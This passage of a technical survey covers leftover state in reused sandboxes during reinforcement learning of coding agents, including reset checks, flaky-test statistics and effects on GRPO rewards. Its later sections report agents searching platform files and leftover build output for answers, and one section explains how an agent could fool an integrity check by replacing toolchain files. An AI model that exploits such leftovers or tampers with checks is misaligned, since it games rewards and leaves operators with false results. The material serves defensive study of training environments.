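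Yan and colleagues replayed 69,812 gradings with this rule. It retired two of three faulty sandboxes early and prevented three wrong results, while creating only 0.12% more sandboxes for tasks from SWE-Gym. It also retired three healthy sandboxes because of flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, and it couldn't catch a fault without an earlier verdict for comparison. A stricter rule retired 135 healthy sandboxes and created 18.7% more.

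### How often Sandman needed a new sandbox

The share of checks that ended with a new sandbox differed enormously between two collections of tasks:

| Task collection | Checks | New sandbox needed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 64,199 | 8 | 0.01% |
| SWE-Gym | 2,505 | 593 | 23.7% |

Most of these cases involved rebuilt artefacts or changed package metadata. An artefact is a file that a build produces, such as the compiled module that survived Git's cleaning commands in the earlier example. If a project compiles C code before its tests run, each grading run replaces the binary. The new binary can differ from the recorded one even when the source code is the same, because some build tools store dates or file paths in their output. Reinstalling the project has a similar effect because the installer rewrites the package's metadata.

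Such a difference may be harmless, or the rebuilt binary may contain the last patch. Comparing bytes doesn't distinguish these cases, so deleting the sandbox is the safe choice.

A 23.7% failure rate removes much of the benefit of reuse. If every check failed independently at that rate, a sandbox would serve just under four gradings on average, instead of the maximum of nine. In practice, failures probably cluster in projects that rebuild files every time. Sandboxes for those projects would serve only one grading, while others would reach the limit.

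The rates are for grading sandboxes, so they don't measure how often residue occurs in training generally. An agent's own sandbox would probably fail the check more often. The rates also cover only the state that Sandman tracks and exclude sandboxes that changed but that Sandman could restore.

These figures also don't measure how often rewards were wrong. A rebuilt file may not affect the tests, and a sandbox that passes the check may still contain an untracked change that does. Yan and colleagues examined the effect on results separately, by adding residue on purpose.

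### Checking from outside the sandbox

Sandman's check can find accidental changes, but it offers little protection against code written to fool it. Sandman mounts execd read-only, so a patch can't easily alter the program. But execd relies on the image's own copies of Bash and Python, which the patched code could alter because it runs with administrator rights in the same sandbox.

General Reasoning assumes agents will use any capability they have. Its agents have administrator rights and can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including compilers, test inputs and the program that runs the platform's commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox and judge its integrity from a server outside it.

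During setup, the server fetches a list of the toolchain files (the compilers and related programs) and grading files, with each file's change time, and keeps this list as the baseline. When an agent submits its work, the server fetches a new list and compares it with the baseline. It repeats the comparison after grading, before it gives any reward, because the submitted code could alter files while it runs.

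A file's change time is harder to forge than its modification time. Linux programs can set the modification time to any date, as archive tools do when they unpack old files. The kernel sets the change time from the system clock whenever a file's contents or properties change. To forge it, an agent would have to change the clock, which the sandbox doesn't allow. A replaced compiler therefore has a new change time even if its name, size and modification time match the original.

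The change time is also updated when a program rewrites a file with identical contents or briefly changes its permissions, so a legitimate build can look like tampering. Zarov and colleagues measure again before they block a submission, and they repeat the check at every call instead of storing a verdict, so a mistaken block does not become permanent. In 23 of its code repositories, the team fixed environments that had blocked legitimate builds or hidden results, a count that covers all its safeguards.

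The comparison takes place outside the sandbox, but programs inside it still produce the list. Zarov and colleagues rejected the idea of first hashing those programs to confirm that they are the originals. They considered this circular, because tools in the same sandbox would have to calculate the hash, and an agent could have altered those tools too. Uploading a trusted checking program doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent controls the shell that starts the program and could present clean files while it runs.

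The team concedes that a coordinated replacement of several tools could hide the changes. A crude replacement of one tool would show up, because the list includes the directories that contain the tools. The team has not seen an agent attempt a coordinated replacement, and it keeps records outside the sandbox of every tool call, so searching them for writes to system directories would reveal an attempt.

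An operator who controls the server can read the sandbox's files from the host instead of relying on the sandbox's tools. With overlayfs, for instance, a program on the host can inspect the upper layer. The agent would then have to break out of the container to falsify the comparison.

### Tests that pollute shared state

In software testing, a polluter is a test that leaves behind a change in shared state. A victim is a test that passes alone but fails after a polluter, and a cleaner is a test that resets the shared state so that the victim passes again, according to *On the Use of Mutation in Injecting Test Order-Dependency* (2021). In a reused grading sandbox, the polluter is an earlier grading, the victim is a later one, and the cleaner is Sandman's restoration step.

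A polluter can go unnoticed for a long time. Developers of Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets, wrote a test that changed a shared directory setting and never changed it back. No other test used the setting at the time. They later added one that did, and it passed because Java ran it before the polluter. After Java 7 made the order of tests unpredictable, the new test failed whenever it ran after the polluter. The developers would have found the problem when they wrote the first test if they had compared the state before and after it ran.

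*Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) describes PolDet, a tool that makes this comparison for Java programs. It examines files and the heap, the memory where a program keeps its objects. Java tests often run in one process, so an object that one test changes stays changed for the next.

PolDet treats the heap as a graph. The nodes are objects and simple values, and the links are the objects' fields. The graph's roots are static fields, the variables through which every test can reach shared objects. Let *G* be the graph before a test and *G*′ the graph after it, and let *C* be the set of roots that exist both times. PolDet considers the heap unchanged if

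*G*|*C* ≈ *G*′|*C*,

where *G*|*C* is the part of *G* reachable from *C*. The symbol ≈ means that the objects in the two graphs match one to one, with the same fields and values. A test can therefore replace an object with an identical copy without causing an alarm.

The comparison uses only common roots because Java loads each class when the program first uses it, which adds new static fields. PolDet therefore misses a change if the same test loads a class and then alters its static fields.

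Gyori and colleagues tested PolDet on 6,105 tests from 26 projects. It initially flagged 575, many of them because of counters in a testing library or times recorded by Java's memory management. After the researchers excluded such fields, 324 reports remained. They judged 194 of these (60%) relevant, meaning that someone could write a reasonable test whose result depended on the reported change. Many of the rest involved lazy initialisation, in which a program calculates a value on first use and keeps it. This changes the object, but any test that reads the value gets the same result.

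A wider comparison brought little benefit. When the researchers loaded all classes in advance, total reports rose from 324 to 468, but relevant reports rose only from 194 to 203. The average running time increased from 4.5 to 12.3 times that of the tests alone.

Later papers handled this trade-off differently. In *Finding Polluter Tests Using Java PathFinder*, Yi, Wei and colleagues built a version of PolDet that ignores all the testing framework's own fields and every field with "cache" in its name or its class's name. It found 26 polluters among 1,242 tests, but the cache rule can also hide real pollution. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2022) point to PolDet's many false alarms and argue that a tool should find as many problem tests as possible while favouring those worth fixing. They also describe tests that pass on the first run but leave behind a change that makes them fail on the second. Such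 tests matter for reused grading sandboxes, which run the same tests repeatedly.

The balance between memory and files is different in agent training. PolDet found only eight tests that polluted the file system, and all eight just left new temporary files. It checked only the project's directory and /tmp, so it could have missed changes elsewhere. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) traces 13 order-dependent tests in seven projects to shared files, and 39 in two projects to shared mocks, which stand in for real components during tests.

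A normal grading run starts a new test process, so changes to the previous process's memory disappear. Files and background programs remain, and they are the main concern for Sandman. PolDet's heap comparison is more relevant to services that keep an interpreter running between tasks.

### How much of the sandbox to compare

A wider comparison misses less but flags more harmless changes:

| Scope | What it can find | What it misses | Typical false alarms |
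|---|---|---|---|
| Selected fields | Kinds of change the operator expects | Everything not on the list | Rebuilt files, package metadata |
| Hash of every file | Any change in file contents | Running programs, shared memory | Logs, caches, Python bytecode |
| Overlayfs upper layer | Any file changed through overlayfs | Mounted directories, running programs | Temporary files, rewrites with the same contents |
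| Memory | Altered objects and settings in running programs | Files | Counters, caches, lazy initialisation |

Comparing file sizes takes less computation than hashing but can miss small edits. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) measures how much data agents leave on disk, and in 509 sandboxes it treated an existing file as unchanged if its size was the same. This method is good enough for measuring storage, because the files that changed in size had originally held only about 32,000 bytes, while the measured footprint totalled 1.4 gigabytes. But changing a version number from 1.4 to 1.5 leaves the file size the same and can affect whether a test passes. The released tool now also hashes every file in the baseline.

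Hashing the whole file system creates the opposite problem. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, built images twice from the same instructions for 1,123 software projects. Only 30 pairs (2.7%) were identical. Fixing the timestamps made another 209 identical, but 79% of the images still differed. In 954 detailed comparisons, these were the common causes:

| Difference between two builds | Share of comparisons |
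|---|---|
| Timestamps and other file metadata | 100% |
| Formatting or order of files | 78% |
| System logs | 43% |
| Caches and databases | 37% |
| Compiled artefacts | 20% |
| Package manager's records | 6% |

These percentages are not false-alarm rates for resets, because two sandboxes started from the same stored image begin with the same files. But using a sandbox changes many of the kinds of file that differ between builds. Installing a package adds lines to a log, and importing a Python module can create a bytecode file, a compiled copy that makes later imports faster. Solarin found that bytecode files differed between builds because they contain timestamps by default.

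Ignoring all bytecode would remove these alarms but could hide a real problem, since Python may run the saved bytecode instead of compiling the source again. It is safer to delete bytecode before recording the baseline and before each comparison, or to stop Python from writing it. The same applies to other files that programs can recreate, as long as deleting them doesn't change how the tests run. An operator can safely ignore a log only if no test reads it.

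Only the files in the upper layer need checking, not the whole image. Comparing their hashes with those of the originals then rules out files that a program rewrote without changing their contents. PolDet uses a similar shortcut, rehashing only files with a new modification time, which is adequate for tests that don't try to hide their changes.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the upper layer shows the combined result of all changes but not which command made each change. An operator who wants to trace a change to a particular grading has to add a new layer for each grading.

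Even if every file matches the baseline, the comparison doesn't cover running programs. Comparing all their memory byte by byte would be of little use, because normal operation changes memory constantly. Restarting the programs is simpler unless the operator can define which objects in memory matter, as PolDet does.

An operator can find harmless differences by running the same commands in several new sandboxes and comparing the results. *Themis* (2026), a tool for checking file systems, uses this kind of test. It ignores details such as when a file was last read and calculates a fingerprint of the rest. Three runs of the same six operations, each on a newly formatted disk, gave identical fingerprints.

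If fingerprints from clean sandboxes differ, the operator can look for the cause and decide whether to exclude it from the comparison. Excluding too much is the worse mistake because it can let residue into the next grading, while leaving in a harmless difference only uses up an extra sandbox.

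## Testing whether residue changes the result

An outcome test directly measures whether residue affects grading. The operator grades the same patch in a used sandbox and in a new one, then compares the verdicts. A baseline comparison doesn't show this, because it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

A disagreement doesn't prove that residue was the cause, because some tests pass or fail by chance. Let *q*ₙ be the probability that a patch passes in a new sandbox, and *q*ᵤ the probability that it passes in a used one. If each sandbox grades the patch once, the verdicts disagree with probability

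*D* = *q*ᵤ(1 − *q*ₙ) + *q*ₙ(1 − *q*ᵤ).

If the patch passes 90% of the time in both sandboxes, residue doesn't affect its pass rate, but the verdicts still differ in 18% of pairs. The operator therefore also has to compare new sandboxes with one another.

### Sandman's planted-residue experiment

Yan and colleagues tested Sandman's reuse of grading sandboxes by planting residue on purpose and mixing it with real patches. The experiment had three arms, each with 787 gradings on 86 task instances:

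| Arm | Gradings | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reset | 787 | 64 |
| Checked reuse (comparison with the baseline, then restoration or deletion) | 787 | 0 |
| Not named, presumably new sandboxes | 787 | Not reported |

The paper doesn't identify the remaining arm, but it probably used new sandboxes, because the team needed correct outcomes to compare the other arms with. "Plain reset" presumably means Git's two cleaning commands.

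With the plain reset, all 60 gradings that followed a planted contamination gave the wrong outcome, which shows that the residue could change a grading. Without this result, the zero for checked reuse might only mean that the residue was harmless.

The plain reset also gave four wrong outcomes among the other 727 gradings. Yan and colleagues don't explain these errors, but real patches may also have left residue. The overall error rate of 8.1% depends mainly on how often the team planted residue, so it is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary training.

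The team acknowledges that the experiment also does not show that Sandman's check covers all the state that matters. Planting a change that the check tracks tests whether Sandman detects and repairs it. To test coverage, an operator also has to plant changes that the check does not track, such as an edit to a data file deep inside an installed library.

### How much a result of zero failures proves

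Suppose checked reuse gives a wrong outcome on a share *p* of task instances. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent instances is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 86 instances the bound is 3.4%. The experiment therefore can't rule out that checked reuse fails on one task in 30. Tighter bounds need many more clean trials:

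| Upper bound on the failure rate | Independent trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Yan and colleagues state their bound per instance because gradings of the same task share an image, tests and dependencies, so they aren't independent. Using all 787 gradings as *n* would give a bound of 0.38%, but that calculation would treat them as independent. If a task's tests never read the files that a reset misses, all nine gradings will be correct for that reason, and if the tests do read those files, all nine may be wrong. Grading a task again therefore provides more information about that task but little about others.

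Neither of Amazon's collections has enough tasks to give a bound of 0.1%. SWE-bench Verified has 500, and the team examined 2,401 from SWE-Gym. Even a clean result on all 2,401 would only give a bound of 0.12%. But an operator who trains only on a fixed collection can test every task in it and doesn't have to generalise to others.

Only trials in which the tested condition could have changed the result should count towards *n*. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether grading without network access rejects patches that the SWE-bench Pro benchmark had accepted. None of the 281 patches was rejected. But for 222 of them, the offline setting did not change how the grading ran, so their results were no evidence about its effect. The other 59 patches, all for Go projects, give an upper bound of 4.95% on the rejection rate. They came from only 25 tasks,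 and treating tasks as the independent units raises the bound to 11.3%.

Grading a patch in a reused sandbox can't show whether residue is harmful if the sandbox happens to contain none. A patch that fails in every sandbox also can't reveal a reset that turns passes into failures.

### Grading the same patch twice in ordinary use

Yan and colleagues estimated how often ordinary gradings leave harmful changes behind, which planted residue doesn't show. During three pairs of training runs on 86 tasks, they used shadow gradings, which repeat a grading in a new sandbox with the same patch and tests.

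| Original grading | Comparisons | Agreements | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a reused sandbox | 3,646 | 3,642 | 4 |
| In a new sandbox | 2,103 | 2,103 | 0 |

The comparisons between new sandboxes are the control for chance. There were no disagreements among them and four in the larger group, which involved reused sandboxes. This is weak evidence that reuse caused the disagreements, because if four disagreements fell at random among all 5,749 comparisons, there would be a 16% chance of all four landing in the larger group.

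The causes of the four disagreements also suggest that residue was not responsible. Three came from one sandbox with a fault in pytest, a Python testing tool. This appears to be the sandbox described earlier that was defective before its first use. The team deleted it before anyone could inspect it, so the cause of the fault is unknown. The fourth disagreement came from a flaky test.

These results are reassuring about the verdicts but don't show that the baseline check was necessary. Yan and colleagues caution that none of the tasks was known to be sensitive to reuse. The comparison didn't include a plain reset, which might have done just as well on these tasks.

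In a separate set of training runs, the team repeated every grading done in a reused sandbox and 30% of those done in previously unused ones. Here too, four repeats disagreed with the original grading, all involving flaky tests. One of the four original gradings was done in a previously unused sandbox, so reuse can't have caused that disagreement.

Shadow gradings take a lot of computation because each one needs another sandbox and another run of the tests. Sandman's rule for contradictory verdicts, described in the previous section, provides a similar comparison with almost no extra computation, because the earlier verdict can come from any sandbox. Repeated patches are common. Yan and colleagues found only 72,496 distinct patches in 211,625 production attempts.

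Most of the rule's alarms in the replay described earlier were false. But a false alarm only requires replacing one sandbox, while a faulty sandbox can spoil up to nine gradings.

A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two verdicts is wrong. Retiring the sandbox protects later gradings, but correcting the reward requires grading the patch again. If residue affects every grading of a patch in the same way, the verdicts agree and the rule doesn't trigger.

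### Telling residue from flaky tests

*Assurances in Software Testing (2018)* separates two kinds of flaky test. Some fail at random, with the same chance on each run whatever happened before. Others depend on state that changes between runs. Repeating a random test many times gives a reliable estimate of its failure rate, but the result of a state-dependent test also depends on what ran earlier.

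The order of the results can help distinguish residue from random failures. Suppose a sandbox grades the same patch eight times, with four passes followed by four failures. If the four failures were randomly ordered among the eight runs, they would all come last only one time in 70. A lasting change in the sandbox is then more plausible, though a change on the server could produce the same pattern.

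*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) varied test order on a much larger scale. It ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders, and found that 7,571 were flaky. A test counted as order-dependent if its result varied only when the order changed.

| Cause | Share of flaky tests |
|---|---|
| Order of the tests | 59% |
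| Infrastructure, such as a failed installation | 28% |
| Other causes, mostly network access and random numbers | 13% |

To identify infrastructure problems, the researchers divided the fixed-order runs into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without interruption on one machine, with hours between blocks. If a test's results were the same within each block but differed between blocks, they attributed the difference to the infrastructure. A reset test should therefore run used and new sandboxes on the same servers during the same period. If all the new sandboxes run on Monday and all the used ones on Tuesday, a package server outage can look like an effect of residue.

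Repeating a result on one machine isn't enough to rule out an effect from residue. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 old evaluations of coding agents six times each. In 23 cases, all six verdicts contradicted the recorded one. Seven of these contradictions disappeared when the team repeated the reruns on a second machine.

Leftover state can also turn a failure into a pass. When Gruber and colleagues ran the order-dependent tests alone, 3,168 passed, which made them "victims", tests that fail because of an earlier test. Another 738, known as "brittle" tests, failed alone because they needed an earlier test to set something up, such as a database connection. In a reused sandbox, a file left over from an earlier grading can make a brittle test pass, so that an incorrect patch receives a reward.

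Running a test twice in the same process can expose residue that matters for reuse but that reordering tests would miss. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Preempting Flaky Tests via Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests* and found 223 Java tests and 138 Python tests that passed the first time and failed the second. One test checked that a failing command ran four times, but on the second run the counter started from the previous total and reached eight. Of those Java tests, 87% neither caused another test in their suite to fail nor failed because of one, so reordering wouldn't have exposed them.

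These figures don't apply directly to grading sandboxes, because most tests in these studies shared a process. An operator should therefore repeat the whole grading run in the same sandbox, with a new test process each time, and count only the failures that persist.

### Run conditions and known patches

A used sandbox and a new one must also run under the same conditions. Yan and colleagues found that the verdict depended on conditions for 15 of 500 reference patches (the known-correct solutions). They varied eight settings with two values each. To save time, they tested 16 of the 256 possible combinations, chosen to separate the effect of each setting from the joint effect of any two, and graded every patch twice in each. Of the other 485 patches, two failed because of their images, two had flaky tests, and 481 were stable.

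SWE-Gym was more sensitive. Of its 2,401 tasks, 115 (4.8%) gave results that depended on conditions, and another 22 ran out of memory with eight gigabytes but passed with 16. In 116 of 7,514 readings inside grading sandboxes, the memory was eight gigabytes when the job had declared 16, or the reverse. If such a mismatch affected only the used sandboxes in a reset test, its effect would look exactly like residue. Sandman now checks inside each sandbox that the settings match the declared ones before grading.

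Running patches with known verdicts helps find invalid tests before the comparison begins. Sandman requires a task's reference patch to pass twice and an empty patch, which changes nothing, to fail twice. If reuse is enabled, both patches must also give the right results in reused sandboxes. The check takes 0.06–0.14 sandbox-hours per task. Sandman rejected two tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the empty patch passed even in a new sandbox.

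*CodeMidas (2026)*, a method for generating coding tasks, checks each task in six new containers. The unsolved code has to fail in two of them, and the reference solution has to pass in the other four. This catches badly broken tasks but often misses tests that fail only occasionally. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a 66% chance of passing four times in a row. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it takes 170 runs to be 95% sure that an average test isn't flaky for reasons other than the order in which tests run.

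Reference patches can also give a misleadingly good result. Ding and colleagues built a cache of the Go packages that the reference solutions needed, then graded 11 selected tasks offline. Every reference patch passed. But 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed because they used packages or versions missing from the cache, and all six passed once the researchers added them. A reset could have the same fault if it restored only what the reference patch uses, so the test also needs correct patches that solve the task in other ways.

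Experiments need a rule, set in advance, for handling flaky controls. In an extension of their study, Ding and colleagues required the reference patch to pass every time, but one run failed because of an intermittent crash. The same crash explained both rejections they had seen among other patches. The extension was inconclusive under their own rules, and dropping the task afterwards would have biased the result. They recommend screening for flaky tasks and setting the number of repetitions before the comparison.

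### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these controls. It tests a reset method on a sample of tasks before the operator uses it in training.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Name images by digest, declare the network, processor, memory and time settings, and confirm them inside every sandbox.
2. **Screen the tasks.** Grade the reference patch, an empty patch and several other correct patches repeatedly in new sandboxes on different servers. Exclude unstable tasks according to a rule chosen beforehand.
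3. **Plant one change at a time.** First grade without a reset, to confirm that the change can affect the verdict. Then plant it again in another sandbox, reset that sandbox in the usual way and repeat the grading.
4. **Mix in controls.** Grade the same patches in new sandboxes on the same servers, in random order. Include pairs in which both sandboxes are new.
5. **Vary the history.** Grade patch B after patch A, A after B, and each patch after itself. Continue up to the maximum number of reuses, since small changes can accumulate.
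6. **Count tasks, not gradings.** Use only tasks on which the planted change had an effect before the reset, and calculate the bound from their number.

| State | What to plant | What to check after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A compiled module that makes the empty patch pass | Whether the empty patch fails again |
| Packages | An altered data file deep inside a library, with the version number unchanged | Whether the reference patch passes again |
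| Credentials | A harmless token for a test service | Whether a later sandbox contains a copy, and whether the service still accepts it |
| Caches | A marked package under the name and version that the task requests | Whether another sandbox installs the marked package |

Credentials need a separate check because a leftover token usually doesn't affect the tests. To check whether an altered package in a cache changed the result, the control sandbox needs an empty cache or a copy made before the package was altered. If it read from the same cache, both gradings would use the altered package and produce the same wrong verdict. For state in a shared kernel, the control sandbox needs to run on a different server.

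Planted changes cover only what the operator thought of, so the last part of the test should use residue from real episodes. *SWE-Residual* recreates such residue on command-line tasks by replaying an earlier agent's commands in a new container, then saves the files and running processes. Before using a saved state, it checks that an agent can work in it and that the tests still give a valid result. Each attempt starts from a separate copy of the saved state, so one attempt can't change the residue for the next.

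Replaying commands doesn't always recreate the original state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures (2026)* describes a stricter method that compares the command's output, the changed files and Git's status with the original record after every step, and drops the episode at the first mismatch. An operator who uses this method should report how many episodes it excluded, because episodes that depended on the network or on timing are the hardest to replay and may leave the most unusual residue.

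## What leftover state does to rewards and learning

Leftover state can change an attempt, the reward for it, or both. How much this harms the model depends on how the learning algorithm turns rewards into updates. Amazon's training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task.

### How one false pass enters an update

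For each task, the trainer collects a group of attempts and their rewards, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of reward errors, give the formula for the advantage of attempt *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if that attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

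If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If residue in one grading sandbox turns one of these failures into a pass, the mean becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The false pass gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and the other seven attempts get about −0.38 each. The update then pushes the model towards an attempt that was no better than the rest.

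| Group of eight | Correct advantages | Advantages with residue |
|---|---|---|
| All fail, but residue makes one pass | 0 | +2.65 for the false pass, −0.38 for the others |
| All pass, but residue makes one fail | 0 | −2.65 for the false fail, +0.38 for the others |
| Four pass, and residue makes a fifth pass | +1 for passes, −1 for fails | +0.77 for passes, −1.29 for fails |
| All fail, but residue makes all eight pass | 0 | 0 |

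The last row could result from an altered package in a cache that all the grading sandboxes share. The agent doesn't learn wrong behavior from this, but the task is wasted and the average reward is inflated.

False passes matter most on hard tasks. If residue makes 1% of failing attempts pass, about 7.7% of groups with eight true failures will contain at least one false pass. At the same false-pass rate, about half of all passes will be false on a task that the model really solves 1% of the time.

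Some variants of GRPO change the size of the effect. DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are the same, so it would drop a group of eight failures, but one false pass keeps the group in. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a false pass among seven failures counts 1.75 times as much as a true pass in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times in ordinary GRPO.

### Random errors and errors that agents can trigger

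Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Let *ρ*⁺ be the probability that a wrong attempt passes and *ρ*⁻ the probability that a correct one fails. If errors depend on nothing else, an attempt whose correct reward is *r*\* receives an average reward of

*ρ*⁺ + (1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻) *r*\*.

Subtracting the group's mean cancels the constant *ρ*⁺, so the errors only shrink the difference in expected reward between right and wrong attempts. With 2% false passes and 1% false fails, that difference is 97% of what it would be without errors, and learning should be slightly slower.

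Models differ in how well they learn when some rewards are wrong. After training with the rewards for 40% of questions deliberately flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In a study of coding tasks, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts lowered scores by at most two points, but flipping them for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Leftover state in a single grading sandbox resembles flipping the rewards for individual attempts, because it can affect some attempts in a group and not others.

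These error rates are far higher than any measured for checked reuse, where Amazon's shadow gradings disagreed in about 0.1% of cases. Weak tests caused more errors. Yan and colleagues found that, for two tasks, 19.0–22.9% of the passes used in training were wrong. Errors from those tasks alone accounted for 0.31–0.37% of all rewards in one production campaign.

A reward error is much more harmful if the model can learn to trigger it. In one arithmetic experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Training with this checker reduced the model's true success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it wasn't rewarded often enough. By the same logic, a model can more easily learn to exploit a directory that reliably contains answers than residue that helps attempts at random.

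False failures can also depend on the agent's behaviour. Suppose a reused grading sandbox keeps an old compiled module and doesn't rebuild it. A correct change to the C source then has no effect and fails, while a workaround in Python passes, so training teaches the model to avoid C. A trainer can retry or drop a crashed session, but it treats the zero reward from a false failure as a real result. Zarov and colleagues argue that these false zeros bias learning as well as adding noise. They first noticed many kinds of environment fault in the agents' attempts, after code review had missed them.

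### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

Residue in an agent's own sandbox can change how the agent works even if the grading is correct. *SWE-Residual* measures an extreme case. Its 198 starting states cover 111 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Each state was left by an earlier agent that submitted its work on the same task as complete but failed the hidden tests. The next agent gets the original request and the altered environment, but no information about the earlier attempt.

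The tests and time limits are the same as for a clean start, so the two success rates are directly comparable:

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean start → leftover work | Drop in points | Terminal-Bench, clean start → leftover work | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% → 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% → 14.3% | 33.3 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% → 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% → 12.7% | 20.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% → 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% → 14.3% | 23.8 |
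| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% → 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% → 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% → 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% → 20.6% | 22.2 |

Most agents accepted the inherited changes too readily. In 58.9–88.2% of the failed attempts on DeepSWE, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the start. From a clean start, the same agents passed 72.8–88.4% of those tests. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started again. In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash ran the project's own tests, saw them pass and submitted the work without editing a file.

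The benchmark's developers selected states that look finished, so these states are not typical of what a reset leaves behind. The median DeepSWE state passes 98.4% of the hidden tests. The developers also excluded attempts whose only lasting changes were build outputs, caches and logs, which an incomplete reset is especially likely to miss. Git's two cleaning commands would remove most of the DeepSWE changes. The large drops therefore show what can happen when even the repository isn't restored and the next agent gets the same task.

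Mixed starting states also undermine the comparison within a GRPO group. Suppose Gemini-3.8-Flash makes eight attempts at DeepSWE tasks, four from clean starts and four from leftover work. At the success rates in the table, the average reward is 0.46. Attempts from clean starts average 0.26 above that and the others 0.26 below, largely because of where they started. If the trainer assigns starts independently of what the agent does, this mainly makes the updates noisier rather than favouring a particular behaviour. *SWE-Residual* tests finished models, so it doesn't measure the effect on training.

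### Amazon's six paired training runs

In the closest published test of how sandbox reuse affects a trained model, Yan and colleagues compared six paired runs at Amazon. In each pair, one run used the original grading system and the other used a version that added checks to exclude unsuitable tasks, a pool of grading sandboxes with checked reuse, and access tokens for those sandboxes. They chose the outcome measure and the analysis before starting.

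Each run lasted 150 steps, with four groups of eight attempts per step, so a single contaminated group can supply a quarter of an update. The team then tested every model eight times on each of 112 tasks it had not trained on, and graded all the results in new sandboxes. Any difference in the scores therefore comes from the models rather than the test sandboxes.

| Pair | With the package | Original grading | Difference in points |
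|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 48.1% | −5.25 |
| 2 | 47.2% | 47.2% | 0.00 |
| 3 | 51.1% | 52.2% | −1.12 |
| 4 | 44.9% | 48.1% | −3.24 |
| 5 | 45.3% | 47.7% | −2.34 |
| 6 | 45.3% | 47.3% | −2.01 |
| Mean | 46.1% | 48.4% | −2.33 |

The average pass rate was 2.33 points lower with the package (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 4.22 points lower). An exact test that makes fewer assumptions gave a *p*-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible for that test with one tie among six pairs. The evidence for a real drop is therefore suggestive but not strong.

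All the changes were made together, so it is impossible to tell which one caused the drop. The checks removed three of the 89 training tasks, and those three tasks had supplied 2.5% of the rewards in the original runs. The pool was also the undersized one described earlier, and its delays can change which attempts reach the learner first in asynchronous training.

Wrong rewards caused by residue probably don't explain the result, because repeat gradings from these runs disagreed only on flaky tests. To isolate the effect of reuse, both runs in a pair would need the same tasks, the same access controls and enough sandboxes. Even then, if the results varied as much as they did here, six pairs would give a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, so the experiment could miss a smaller effect.

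### Agents that look for leftovers

Agents also deliberately look for leftover state. Huang and colleagues report that agents in DSec searched files and communication channels managed by the platform for answers left there. They don't say how often this happened or how much reward agents gained from it. They conclude that checking an agent's final output can't reliably show whether it solved the task as intended.

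Agents that search for leftovers sometimes find them. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mix of tasks, describes models that copied existing implementations during early training. In one case, leftover build output contained the code the model was supposed to write, and the model found it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) traces some leaks to builders who had applied the reference solution while preparing the environment, a problem described earlier for snapshots. Its developers warn that training can reinforce such shortcuts.

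The reinforcement needs no connection between episodes, because the agent searches for an answer, uses it and gets the reward within one attempt. If that attempt is the only one of eight to pass, it gets the full advantage of +2.65, and the update makes both the search and the use of the answer more likely. More attempts in the next group will include a search. The task stops reinforcing the search once all eight attempts pass, but by then the model has learned to search.

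Persistence gives agents another way to spread a discovery. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 software tasks in one continuous session. The conversation and home directory carried over between tasks, but the repository was set to each task's starting commit. In a pilot run, a misconfigured container left later commits readable. Agents discovered this on early tasks, used it to retrieve the correct patches and reached 100% success by the third task. The exploit never appeared when each task had its own session, because the reset erased what the agent had discovered.

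The team excluded this run from its results and gives few details, so it is only an anecdote. It also involved agents whose weights didn't change. During training, a complete reset removes the agent's notes, but the weights can still carry a discovery from one episode to the next.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested the effect of memory more systematically. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, in an environment that contained a hidden way to see the solution. Three models found it in some of their 20 runs, often after several games. A model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

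### Whether poor resets teach agents to gather and keep resources

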